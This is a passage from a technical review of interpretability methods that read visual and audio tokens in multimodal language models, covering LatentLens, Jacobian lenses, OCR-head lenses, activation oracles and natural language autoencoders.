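| Molmo-7B-D | 86 |
| Molmo-72B | 78 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55–62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 33–35 |

The Allen Institute for AI's *Molmo 7B-D* model card lists Qwen2-7B as the language model, and *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, lists Qwen2-72B for Molmo-72B. Krojer and colleagues are therefore wrong to attribute both models' high scores to an OLMo language model, which would have made Molmo the closest to their own set-up. The embedding lens did worst with Qwen2 in the controlled pairs, yet it reached 70 per cent on Molmo-72B. Training data may be a better explanation, because the Molmo models learned from PixMo, which also supplied the captions for the nine adapters. Size alone can't explain the low scores of the 32B and 34B models, since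 Molmo-72B is larger than both.

DINOv2's tokens were about as interpretable as those of the encoders trained on captions. With LLaMA3, they scored 77.4 per cent, compared with 62.3 for SigLIP's. DINOv2 was never trained on text, but its adapter was, so the link with words could have formed in the adapter. But the DINOv2 models wrote much worse captions, scoring 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10 on an automatic test where the CLIP and SigLIP models scored 6.6 to 7.1. For pictures of written text, DINOv2's tokens matched generic words such as "screenshot", which may well fit the picture but don't identify the words on the screen.

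### How much a fitting word shows

Getting one suitable word out of five is a fairly easy test. If each word independently had a probability $p$ of being acceptable, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-(1-p)^5$$

If $p$ were 20 per cent, the success rate would be about 67 per cent, close to LatentLens's average. The real acceptance rate per word is probably higher, because the five words often resemble each other. Even so, 68 per cent of tokens being interpretable doesn't mean that 68 per cent of the words are right. Roughly a quarter to a third of the accepted interpretations were abstract or global. A global word isn't necessarily a mistake, since a patch's vector may hold information from elsewhere in the picture, but it doesn't describe the patch.

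The score also needs a baseline. Krojer and colleagues report that it was 11.7 per cent after the first 100 of 12,000 training steps, which they call near-random. Another of their experiments suggests that the baseline could be much higher. They retrained the adapter for OLMo and CLIP under different conditions and compared the new readouts with the original ones:

| Change in training | Interpretable, per cent | Words shared with original, out of 5 | Phrases shared, out of 5 |
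|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | – | – |
| Different random seed | 72.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Single matrix as adapter | 72.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Language model trained too | 77.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Answering only "top" or "bottom" | 38.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The model in the last row learned only to predict whether an object was in the top or bottom half of the picture. It still scored 38.1 per cent, because the lens kept returning a few generic words that fit many photographs, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Some of the words that GPT-5 accepted most often across the main models were similarly broad, such as "black", "white" and "foreground".

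A random-match baseline would show how much this matters. The judge could receive the lens's five words for a patch in a different photograph, which would keep the lens's usual vocabulary but remove its connection with the image. If these mismatched words scored 12 per cent, most of LatentLens's 68 per cent would depend on the patch, but if they scored 38 per cent, the lens would beat words from the wrong picture by only 30 points.

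The other lenses need their own baselines because their candidates are different. LatentLens's candidates are words that people used to describe photographs. The candidates for the embedding lens and the logit lens are the whole vocabulary, and their readouts included programming terms such as "urlencoded" and "classpath". Some of LatentLens's advantage may therefore come from a more suitable list of candidates rather than from context. Restricting the other lenses to the 26,862 tokens in the index would separate the two effects.

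The table also shows that the exact words are less stable than the overall score. Changing only the random seed replaced half of the five words, although Krojer and colleagues say the new ones expressed very similar concepts.

### What the corpus contributes

Using less of the index made surprisingly little difference to the share of tokens that were interpretable. In a test on three of the controlled pairs, that share was 71.6 per cent with the full index, 72.5 per cent with a tenth of it, 67.3 per cent with a hundredth, and 58.4 per cent with a thousandth, which is at most about 4,300 hidden states. Krojer and colleagues take this to mean that a smaller index mainly makes descriptions less precise. It also means that this share measures precision poorly, since a judge who accepts "building" may give no extra credit for "belfry".

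The choice of phrases may matter more than their number. Visual Genome mostly describes objects in everyday scenes, and 45 to 50 per cent of the words that LatentLens returned were nouns. Colour words made up 5 to 6 per cent in early layers and about 3 per cent in later ones, while words for shape and texture each stayed below 1 per cent. These shares could reflect what visual tokens contain or what people wrote about the photographs. Comparing them with the shares in the index would help distinguish these explanations. Krojer and colleagues warn that the lens may work less well for specialised scientific images and non-Western settings, which Visual Genome covers poorly.

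The phrases around the words are often useful but can mislead. In 50 cases where GPT-5 had accepted the best match, the researchers judged that the preceding words improved the description in 64 per cent, made no difference in 28 per cent and were misleading in 8 per cent. For one patch, the three best phrases were about a bear's paws in "swirling grass", white swirls on the tail of a plane, and a cat's frizzy tail. All three describe a swirling or frizzy texture, but a reader who took any one of them as a caption would probably get the object wrong.

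The limit of 20 phrases per token can also change which word ranks as the best match. The team had GPT-4o rewrite the words before the matching token over six rounds, keeping the versions closest to the visual token. The phrase "a white and black peaked building with a peaked roof" had a cosine of 0.415 with one visual token, and "grand arched beige building" raised it to 0.463. The search improved the best match for 17 of 20 visual tokens, by 0.017 on average. In seven cases, a different word became the best match once it had a more suitable context.

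### Why image tokens match middle layers

LatentLens also records which layer each matching hidden state came from. Visual tokens at the input usually matched hidden states from later layers rather than the earliest stored ones, where text has changed least. With OLMo and SigLIP, most of the nearest neighbours of input-level visual tokens came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the closest matches came from layer 16 for visual tokens at every depth. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap and found it in all six finished models, although in Qwen2-VL the matches came from only as late as layer 4.

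These results suggest that the image encoder and adapter have already done work that the language model does for text in its first layers. A visual token arrives with information from across the picture and needs little more processing. In the nine controlled models, a visual token's cosine similarity to its own input vector often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers, far higher than for text. Visual tokens changed more in Qwen2-VL, whose training had also adjusted the language model. Their cosine similarity fell from 0.96 to 0.10 by the end of the network.

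The layer matches also need a control. For Qwen2 and SigLIP, the hidden states at layer 16 were the best match at every depth, but this would also happen if they were unusually close to vectors of all kinds. Krojer and colleagues checked whether a few extreme dimensions dominated the cosine similarities and found no systematic evidence of this. Passing unrelated vectors through the lens would be a more direct test.

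Fan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way, starting from the unusual length of visual tokens. The longer a hidden state is, the less a layer's addition changes its direction. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to a visual token of length 100. The cosine between the old and new hidden states is

$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{100^2+5^2}}\approx 0.999$$

For a token of length 1, the same addition would reduce the cosine to about 0.20. When Fan and colleagues multiplied LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens by 0.01, the early layers changed them in much the same way as they change text, and the model performed worse at image understanding. The researchers infer that the adapter makes visual tokens long so that they pass through the early layers almost unchanged. But the drop in performance is weak evidence for this, because the model was not trained on such short visual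 tokens.

Their stronger evidence comes from retraining LLaVA-1.5 so that the visual tokens skip the early layers altogether. All scores are out of 100.

| Layer where visual tokens enter | Reading text | Locating objects | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, as usual | 36.9 | 54.0 | 52.7 |
| 4 | 36.6 | 56.4 | 53.2 |
| 5 | 36.7 | 56.8 | 53.3 |
| 6 | 36.6 | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| 8 | 35.9 | 52.7 | 51.9 |
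| 10 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |

*DeepInsert* (Choraria, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. Inserting the visual tokens at layer 4 matched or slightly improved average performance, and inserting them at layer 8 lowered it by about 1 per cent. Layer 4 also gave the best average results for LTU, a model that answers questions about sounds. These models were retrained, so the adapter could adjust to the new entry point. The results therefore show that the early layers are unnecessary, but not that ordinary visual tokens already suit a later layer. In a test more relevant to that question, the team moved the entry point to the middle layers without retraining. The models still worked competently, though they got worse the deeper the tokens entered.

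The experiments agree only roughly on the depth. Late entry worked best at layers 4 to 6, and performance was already falling at layers 8 and 10, whereas LatentLens most often matched input-level tokens to layers 8 to 16. The index stores nothing between layers 4 and 8 or between 8 and 16, so it can't identify the best-matching layer exactly. Fan and colleagues also found that later entry didn't make the tokens easier to name, since the share of tokens whose nearest vocabulary entries included the right object label was almost the same for every entry point from the input to layer 10.

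A more recent study, *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict the idea that visual tokens arrive in a language-like form. The team trained the encoder, adapter and language model together and plotted the hidden states along their three main directions of variation. Image and text tokens formed separate cones in the middle layers and merged only towards the final layers. The team concludes that visual tokens enter as raw representations without linguistic structure.

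Both findings can be true, because a visual token can be far from all words and still be closest to a suitable one. A plot of three directions mainly shows the largest differences, and the modality gap is likely to be among them. In LatentLens, the best-match cosines at layer 16 clustered around 0.15 to 0.2 and 0.35 to 0.4 for several model pairs, so even the nearest words were not very close. Krojer and colleagues suggest that the lower cluster may come from background patches.

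The later layers also process information in ways that a list of nouns wouldn't show. When Suharitdamrong and colleagues removed the finest spatial detail from the visual hidden states, the models became worse at reading text and charts, and removing it in the middle layers caused most of the decline. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) reports that image tokens become largely interchangeable across layers once they stabilise, but that the model needs to keep them through deeper layers for longer answers than for one-word answers.

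### Whether the model uses these words

On the website of the conference that published the paper, Krojer and colleagues tell general readers that the lens can help explain why a model sometimes fails to answer questions about images. The paper doesn't test this. A reviewer asked how they knew that the five words influenced the model's behaviour rather than being a side effect, and Krojer and colleagues answer in an appendix that they don't know.

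Krojer and colleagues tried setting about 30 per cent of the visual tokens to zero, choosing either the interpretable or the uninterpretable ones, to see which did more damage to the captions. Some of the language models behaved strangely, and the team considered the results too preliminary to publish. Tokens from the DINOv2 models were as easy to name as those from other models but led to much worse captions, which is a reason for caution. As a more direct experiment, the team proposes pushing a visual token towards a different word's hidden state and checking whether the caption or answer changes to match.

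## Can a lens account for the layers still to come?

The logit lens treats a hidden state from the middle of a model as if it were the last one. Applied after layer 12 of a 78-layer model, it skips more than 60 layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) proposed the Jacobian lens, which replaces the skipped layers with an estimate of their effect.

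### From a small push to a word

Adding a tiny vector to the hidden state at one position slightly changes the final hidden states at that position and later ones, because the remaining layers carry the change forward. If the vector is small enough, doubling it doubles the effect, so the relation can be described by a matrix called the Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final hidden state per unit of change in one number of the earlier hidden state.

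For example, suppose hidden states have two numbers, the unembedding entries are (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "grass", and the remaining layers simply swap the two numbers. A hidden state of (0, 1) will end up as (1, 0), so the model is heading for "dog". The logit lens ignores the swap and returns "grass". The Jacobian of the swap is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying it by (0, 1) gives (1, 0), so the Jacobian lens returns "dog".

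In a real model the Jacobian differs from one text to the next. A hidden state that represents "dog" might push the model towards "barks" in a story and towards "Hund" in a translation exercise. Gurnee and colleagues want what the hidden state tends to make the model say in general, so they average the Jacobians over 1,000 prompts, over all positions $t$ and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

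$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This gives one matrix for each layer $\ell$. The readout for a hidden state $h$ is then

$$\text{lens}(h)=\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\right)$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling before its output and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. If $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged, the formula is the logit lens. The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ are the word directions that Murphy and Brostow rotated from one model to another.

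Including later positions makes the method better suited to images, because a patch can influence words that the model writes after the image.

In one of six demonstrations on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readout from the intermediate layers showed that the model had recognised an image of a face. Other demonstrations involved a bug in some code and the function of a protein. One image is enough to show that the method can work on images, but not to estimate how often it does.

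### What a linear average misses

Like the logit lens, the original Jacobian lens returns only single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues also found that its readouts were noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

A linear estimate can also miss an effect completely. Suppose the remaining layers square a number $h$ that is −1 half the time and 1 the other half. The output is always 1, but the slope is $2h$, which is either −2 or 2. The average slope is zero, so the lens would show no effect.

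Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out when the average is a good summary. Let $f(h)$ be the average of the final hidden states from the current position onwards. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]=\text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the straight-line fit with the smallest average squared error. Real hidden states are not exactly Gaussian, and the remaining layers are not linear. In Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, the errors from both causes grew with a layer's distance from the output. An unreadable early layer may therefore contain information that the straight-line estimate can't recover.

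The best fit also has a constant term, which the lens leaves out. This term is the same for every input, but it can move some words up the ranking and others down. Words that have little to do with the input may therefore dominate a readout.

Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs carried most of the total effect. Building the lens from only the strongest 20 per cent of pairs raised their score for recovering intermediate concepts from 18.7 to 22.1. Many of the strong pairs linked a position to itself. Such a link helps predict the next word in text, but the model never uses its output at an image patch. A lens for images may therefore need a different average.

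*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) reports on two lenses aimed at the remaining limits. R-Lens changes how effects pass back through the layers and finds some concepts earlier, while Concept Lens scores whole names that take several tokens.

### A dog on grass in GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 is a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected it to a 417-million-parameter image encoder from another model, Kimi K2.6. They froze the encoder and the language model and trained only a 50-million-parameter adapter. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images from many academic subjects, the combined system scored 56.8 per cent with the images and 42.3 per cent without them.

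Lee and colleagues considered two possibilities for where a picture of a dog becomes the concept "dog". The language model might build the concept from simpler visual features over its 78 layers. Alternatively, the encoder and adapter might produce the concept, leaving the language model to translate it into words.

They compared a logit lens with a Jacobian lens on each patch. For a word $w$ with unembedding entry $u_w$, the Jacobian lens uses the direction

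$$v_{w,\ell}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial(u_w\cdot h_{\text{final}})}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

averaged over 23 images. A word's score is $v_{w,\ell}\cdot h_\ell$ with the Jacobian lens and $u_w\cdot h_\ell$ with the logit lens. Only "dog" and "grass" competed, and each patch went to the word with the higher score.

On a photograph of a dog on grass, the logit lens gave "grass" everywhere in the early layers. "Dog" began to win the dog's patches only in the middle layers, much as Neo and colleagues had found for LLaVA. With the Jacobian lens, "dog" won those patches by layer 12, while 70 to 90 per cent of the grass patches stayed with "grass" throughout. (Lee and colleagues give layer 12 in their text but "the first layers" in a figure caption.)

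A probe on the adapter's output, before any layer of GLM-5.2, separated object patches from background patches with an AUC of 0.96, meaning it would rank a random object patch above a random background patch 96 per cent of the time. The language model's 78 layers raised the AUC by at most 0.03.

The adapter's output nevertheless did not resemble word embeddings. After mean-centring, the highest cosine between an image token and any row of the embedding matrix averaged 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors of the same length. An embedding lens would therefore have returned more or less arbitrary tokens, even though a probe could easily find the object. Unlike the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5, these contain information about objects without measurably resembling individual words.

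### How far the dog images go

The results favour the second explanation, in which much of the visual processing happens before the language model. The same matrix applies to every patch at a given layer, so different readouts for dog and grass patches must come from differences in their hidden states. But the matrix also contains an estimate of what the later layers do. A readout of "dog" at layer 12 therefore shows that the hidden state points towards "dog" once those layers have acted on it, though it may not be word-like yet at layer 12.

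The probe and the lens also tested less than full recognition. The probe could tell an object from its background without identifying it as a dog, and the lens could score "dog" above "grass" while scoring thousands of other words above both.

Lee and colleagues also initialized the adapter from the one that had connected the encoder to its original language model, adjusting it with a linear map between the two language models' embeddings. Some of the concepts in its output may come from the original adapter's training rather than from training with GLM-5.2.

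The curves for dog and grass patches average only two photographs, and a colour rule identified the grass. A lens biased towards "dog" could also look good on the dog's patches. Lee and colleagues addressed both problems with a control that used six dog photographs and six cat photographs, all with annotated outlines. For each layer, they took the share of dog patches where "dog" beat "cat" and subtracted the share of cat patches where it did. If "dog" beat "cat" on every patch, the score would be zero.

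The Jacobian lens distinguished the animals from the first layer onwards. The logit lens was weak and unstable before about layer 50, and until about layer 45 it ranked "dog" higher even on patches showing the cats. Twelve photographs are enough to rule out a simple bias toward one word as the explanation, but they provide little evidence of how well the lens would name other objects.

Lee and colleagues also used the directions to change the model's answers. They added the "cat" direction, scaled to 20 per cent of the hidden states' average length, to the hidden states of patches showing a dog. "Cat" then overtook "dog" in 22 to 24 of 24 cases (12 images, two layers each), and the written answers changed too. Adding a random direction, the unembedding entry for "cat", or the average difference between cat and dog images changed at most one case. Adding the "cat" direction to the question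 instead of the image changed none. After the edit, the model still gave the right colour in 11 of 12 cases, so the edit mostly affected the kind of animal.

The same tests mostly failed on smaller systems that combined the encoder with Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. At most one of 12 answers changed at any strength, and the Jacobian readouts were weak, although the models answered the original questions correctly. These models differ from GLM-5.2 in family and training as well as size, so size may not be the reason. Early readability in GLM-5.2 may not carry over to other models.

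### Extending the lens into the encoder

If concepts come from the encoder, a lens should be able to find them there. Huang and Wang's MC-Lens calculates a Jacobian for each layer of the image encoder, the adapter and the language model. Each Jacobian describes that layer's effect on the language model's last layer, so every readout uses the same vocabulary. Most of their detailed results come from Qwen3-VL-8B, and they repeated several tests on eight other models from the Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3 families.

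In a sequence with 576 image tokens and 10 question tokens, a plain average over positions would give the image 98 per cent of the weight. In the language model, Huang and Wang therefore average separately over image tokens, text tokens and the formatting tokens of the prompt, then give the three groups equal weight. In simplified form, the Jacobian for one example is

$$J_\ell=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{p\in c}\sum_{q}\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},q}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}$$

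where $c$ runs over the three groups, $p$ over the positions in a group and $q$ over text positions from $p$ onwards. Leaving image positions out of the last sum removes effects on outputs that the model never uses. The final matrix is the average over many questions about photographs.

Even with this change, raw readouts from image positions were poor, with words such as "photo" and "image" near the top for almost every picture. Huang and Wang therefore subtract the average hidden state over a set of ordinary photographs before applying the lens. They tested this on 128 photographs of 32 kinds of object, averaging the image tokens at layer 32 of the language model. The share of photographs with the object's name among the top ten tokens rose from 0.8 to 69.5 per cent.

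Centring didn't help every readout. When Huang and Wang read each position separately and kept each word's highest score, centring lowered the share from 6.3 to 1.6 per cent. With hundreds of positions, many unrelated words can score highly in at least one, and averaging the positions first may cancel much of this noise.

After centring, object names became easier to read towards the end of Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder and stayed about as readable in the adapter. Readability dropped at the start of the language model, then rose above its earlier level. The information must still be there during the drop, because the language model can access the picture only through the early image tokens. It is probably in a form that the averaged Jacobian handles badly.

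The same lens can map a photograph. Huang and Wang chose a set of object names and coloured each patch by the highest-scoring name. In a picture of a desk, the map labelled the region with a plant pot "cup" at layer 18 of the encoder and "plant" at layer 25. In a kitchen scene, a separate map of colour words put "yellow" on a banana and "blue" on a bowl. A patch stayed blank only if its highest-scoring word ranked below 10,000th in the whole vocabulary, so many of the words on these maps might not appear in a list of the top five or ten.

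### How the question changes the readout

To see how a question affects the readout, Huang and Wang read the last position before the answer, where the model has access to both the image and the question. They used 100 scenes with three objects each and, for each object, wrote a question that described it without naming it. A scene counted as a success at a given layer only if the requested object ranked above the other two for all three questions. A readout unaffected by the question would score zero, because it would rank the same object first every time.

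Success was close to zero in the early layers of Qwen3-VL-8B and rose sharply later. It rose much less when a plain grey image replaced the photograph, so the wording of the questions explained only part of the result. In one picture, a blue cup stood to the left of a yellow book. Asking about the object on the left raised "cup" above "book" and also made "blue" more readable through many of the later layers. Telling the model to ignore the book and name the other object made "book" less readable, although the model answered "cup" with or without that instruction.

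The blank grey image is an important control because a question alone can suggest an answer. For a question about a skateboarding move, "grind" ranked ninth in the whole vocabulary with the grey image and first with the photograph. Without the grey-image result, someone might have credited the whole readout to the photograph.

Huang and Wang say the rise happens in a "workspace", a band of middle layers where information is available for many tasks. But they set the edges of this band by hand, partly from the readout and selection curves, so, as they acknowledge, those curves don't independently confirm where the workspace begins and ends.

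### Changing the country behind an answer

To test whether the model uses a concept that the lens finds, Huang and Wang replaced part of a hidden state with the matching part from another run. In one example, the model saw a Canadian flag, and the question asked for the capital of the country. They took a set of words related to Canada and Australia and found the part of each hidden state that those words' Jacobian directions could express. If the matrix $P$ extracts this part, the edited hidden state is

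$$h'=(I-P)\,h_{\text{Canada}}+P\,h_{\text{Australia}}$$

The first term keeps everything except the country-related part from the run with the Canadian flag, and the second adds the country-related part from a run with the Australian flag.

The choice of words made a large difference. One set contained only the country's name, and another added capitalised forms, translations and related words such as "Canadian". A third set contained the words whose directions together best reconstructed the difference between a flag's hidden state and those of other flags. For Canada, this set included "maple", which ranked only 116th in the readout. A list of the top ten words can therefore miss words whose directions represent much of the concept.

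Across 50 flags, replacing the part expressed by the country's name changed nearly every answer about which country the flag represented. This is not very surprising because the edit covered every layer of the language model, including the last ones, where hidden states already point towards the coming word. The question about capitals is a better test because Huang and Wang excluded their names from the third set. Five words per country from this set redirected nearly every answer, while the broadest set of word forms, with about eight words per country, redirected fewer than half.

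The same kind of edit affected other facts about a country. Changing Ireland to Tunisia, with 25 words for each country, turned "Dublin" into "Tunis" and "EUR" into "TND". Four of six answers became correct for Tunisia, but the internet domain and calling code did not. A longer chain required the code of an airport in the country's capital. Changing Denmark to Jamaica gave "SIN" instead of the correct "KIN", so an edit can disrupt the original answer without producing the intended one.

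Another experiment tested whether the country-related part was enough to produce an answer and whether the model needed it. Adding this part to a run with a grey image restored the right capital in about 85 per cent of cases, using 35 words. Removing it from a run with the real flag seldom made the answer wrong, and only 15 per cent of cases passed both tests. The model could use the part identified by the lens to name the capital, but it could usually name the capital without it too.

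These experiments used simple pictures, each with one obvious label and well-known facts associated with it. It is not yet known whether similar edits could change what a model infers from an ordinary street scene.

### Using the parts of a model that read text

An averaged Jacobian estimates the combined effect of all the remaining layers. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (Feucht, Krojer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses only a few attention heads from those layers, the ones that help a model transcribe text in images.

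To find these heads, they placed random English words on photographs and asked several models to transcribe them. They applied the logit lens to each head's output and scored the head by the probability it gave to the correct word. Replacing the output of each head in the top 10 per cent with its average made the models fail at transcription. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads from the late layers, where most of the high-scoring heads were, impaired transcription less.

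The heads turned out to do more than read text. When Feucht and colleagues redirected the attention of these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to a patch showing a bird's wing, the model wrote "feathers". This suggested a lens that needs no averaging over prompts. When a head attends to a position, it multiplies the hidden state there by one matrix, $W_V$, and the result by another, $W_O$. The team added up these products over all the selected heads:

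$$L=\sum_{\text{heads}}W_O W_V,\qquad \text{lens}(h)=\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(Lh)\right)$$

The matrix $L$ replaces $J_\ell$ but is the same for every layer. It amounts to having all the selected heads attend to one hidden state at once.

This method produced suitable words from layer 0 of the language model, where the logit lens produced mostly noise. It was also much better than the logit lens at telling whether a photograph contained a given object, especially in the early and middle layers. Its advantage in locating the object was smaller. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the average overlap between the predicted and true regions was 0.190, compared with 0.161 for the logit lens, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Patches that hold information about the whole scene may partly explain the low scores.

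Feucht and colleagues also scored their lens with the kind of language-model judge used to evaluate LatentLens. Most models scored about the same with both lenses. On LLaVA-NeXT-34B, where LatentLens had done badly, the new lens scored 40.5 points higher on average across layers. LatentLens therefore scored low on that model more because the lens suited the model poorly than because the visual tokens lacked content that words could name.

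Reversing the matrix turns a word into a direction that can be added to an image. The exact inverse would greatly magnify noise, so the team kept only the strongest directions in $L$. They then removed the part of each image token that pointed towards one concept and added another concept in proportion. When they replaced "ant" with "iPod" in Qwen3-VL-2B, the model described an iPod on a green plant stem, with the ant's reddish-brown colour. Qwen3-VL-8B described a tractor as a revolver modified to look like a classic car, apparently because the wheels and licence plate remained. The edits worked best when the new concept was several times stronger than the one it replaced. This calls for caution, because a strong push can change an answer even if the model doesn't normally rely much on that direction.

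### Training a model to describe activations

Word lists leave the user to work out how the words relate. An activation oracle answers in sentences instead. It is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states, or activations. The user writes a prompt with placeholder tokens followed by a question, and the method inserts the other model's hidden states at the placeholders.

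In November 2026, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu applied this idea to an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*. The generator starts from random noise and removes it in 28 steps. The team compressed its hidden states into 64 vectors and trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions about the finished image using vectors from steps 6, 13 and 21. The training data contained about 2.5 million questions and answers for 500,000 images.

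Some questions were about details that the user's prompt had not specified, such as the colour of the letter for the prompt "capital letter a". The oracle could often answer these at step 6, when the picture was still blurred. At all three steps, it was more accurate than a vision-language model that received the unfinished picture. This advantage was partly due to training, because the oracle had learned from this generator and the other model had not. In a stronger control, the oracle received hidden states from the wrong image and was much less accurate, which shows that its answers depended on the particular image.

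Accuracy for layout, lighting and viewpoint improved little after step 6, while accuracy for texture, clothing and colour improved considerably. The generator may settle the first three features before the others. But the oracle could also miss information that is already present. As Yamamoto and colleagues note, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the information is absent or the oracle failed to extract it.

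They also worked backwards through the oracle to adjust the generator until the oracle gave a desired answer, such as "Pencil" for the medium. Under the strictest limit on how much the image could change, this produced the intended feature in 40.6 per cent of images, compared with 16.8 per cent for an established editing method. The adjustments would probably not have changed the pictures as intended if the oracle had learned only accidental patterns in the hidden states. However, language models judged both the answers and the edits, and the team didn't check those judgements against human ones.

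Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026 for text activations, need no correct answers for their main training. One copy of a model, the verbaliser, turns a hidden state $h$ into a short description. Another copy, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector $\hat h$. Training rewards descriptions that make the two vectors similar. The usual score is

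$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always returning the average. The versions for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8, so 20 to 40 per cent of the variation was lost. Each version also covered only one layer, and information at other depths could escape it entirely.

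Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that even a perfect reconstruction score wouldn't make the descriptions true. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "Paris" for every hidden state about dogs and "London" for every one about cats. The reconstructor could learn this code and recover the vectors, although both descriptions would be false. In practice, the verbaliser first learns from summaries written by Claude, and a penalty keeps it close to that style. These measures keep the descriptions readable but don't check each claim against the model's processing.

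The strongest defence of the method comes from tests outside the reconstruction score. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit" and changed the word to "mouse". They reconstructed a vector from each version and added the difference between the two to the model, which then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such results connect a hidden state to behaviour but point out that several descriptions could pass the same test. For example, a state described as the model's belief that someone is testing it might only track how artificial the prompt looks. Making the prompt more realistic would change the state under either description.

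## How are speech and other sounds read out?

Audio models built like LLaVA pass their language model a sequence of audio tokens, which researchers read with the same lenses as visual tokens. Each audio token covers a fixed slice of time. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues, 2025) gives the slice as 40 milliseconds for Qwen2-Audio, which is shorter than most speech sounds. A half-second word therefore spans about 12 tokens. In SALMONN, another speech model, a token covers 340 milliseconds, or three to four speech sounds. In both models, a token rarely lines up with a word.

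Speech has a transcript, so researchers can check a readout word by word instead of asking a judge whether it fits. But the transcript doesn't record the speaker's age or mood, and a lion's roar has no transcript. To check readouts of non-speech sounds and paralinguistic content (what a voice conveys beyond its words), researchers need labels such as "lion" or "angry".

Most audio models process a recording with an encoder before passing it to the language model. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) describes an exception, Gemma 4 12B, which turns every 40 milliseconds of raw sound into a token with a single linear map. Such a slice is too short to contain a whole word, so a readout at this model's input could at best reflect a speech sound. In models with an encoder, the input tokens may already represent whole words.

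### The nearest word to a slice of speech

Ògúnrèmí and colleagues looked for such words in SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, using 1,000 recordings in each of 12 languages. For every vector $q$ that the adapter produced, they found the nearest row of the embedding matrix:

$$\alpha=\arg\max_i\ \cos(q-m,\;E_i-m)$$

Here $E_i$ is the row for token $i$, and $m$ is the average of all the rows. The formula subtracts $m$ from the audio vector as well, whereas Bhalla and colleagues subtracted a separate average for each modality in CLIP. If all audio vectors differ from word vectors in the same way, that difference remains after the subtraction and can pull unrelated sounds towards the same tokens.

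The team then lined up the tokens with the words of the transcript and gave each word the first of these verdicts that applied:

1. Transcription: one of its tokens is the word itself.
2. Translation: one of its tokens is a translation of the word.
3. Related meaning: a token is close enough to the word in a separate set of multilingual word vectors (a cosine of about 0.54 or more).
4. Transliteration: the tokens, read aloud, contain at least half of the word's speech sounds in the right order.

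In one French recording, the speaker said "il est mort à osaka mardi" ("he died in Osaka on Tuesday"). The tokens at "mort" spelled "died", which is a translation. The token at "mardi" was "Sunday", which counted as related in meaning although it is the wrong day. The token at "osaka" was "cal", which passed none of the tests.

At most half of the words received a verdict, depending on the model and language. More than 90 per cent of the nearest tokens in SALMONN and Phi-4-Multimodal were English, whatever the speaker's language, while Qwen2-Audio also returned many Chinese ones. SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio often gave a translation or a related word, even for speech in languages outside their known training data. Phi-4-Multimodal mostly spelled out sounds. Its tokens for the Italian word "desiderio" included "desider", "tidal" and "ior".

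Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest that this depends on the encoder. SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio use Whisper, which was trained both to transcribe speech and to translate it into English, while the encoder of Phi-4-Multimodal was trained only to transcribe. The three models also differ in their adapters and language models, so this is still a hypothesis. The transliteration test is also rather loose. The French word "vivez" passed with two of its four sounds matched, and Qwen2-Audio produced nine tokens for that word, which makes chance matches more likely.

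Probes on the same vectors show how the adapter changes the encoder's output. The table's last column is the rank correlation between the similarity of two sentences' vectors and people's judgements of how similar the sentences are in meaning.

| Vectors | Speech sounds identified, per cent | Words identified, per cent | Sentence meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, encoder | 84.3 | 78.3 | 0.09 |
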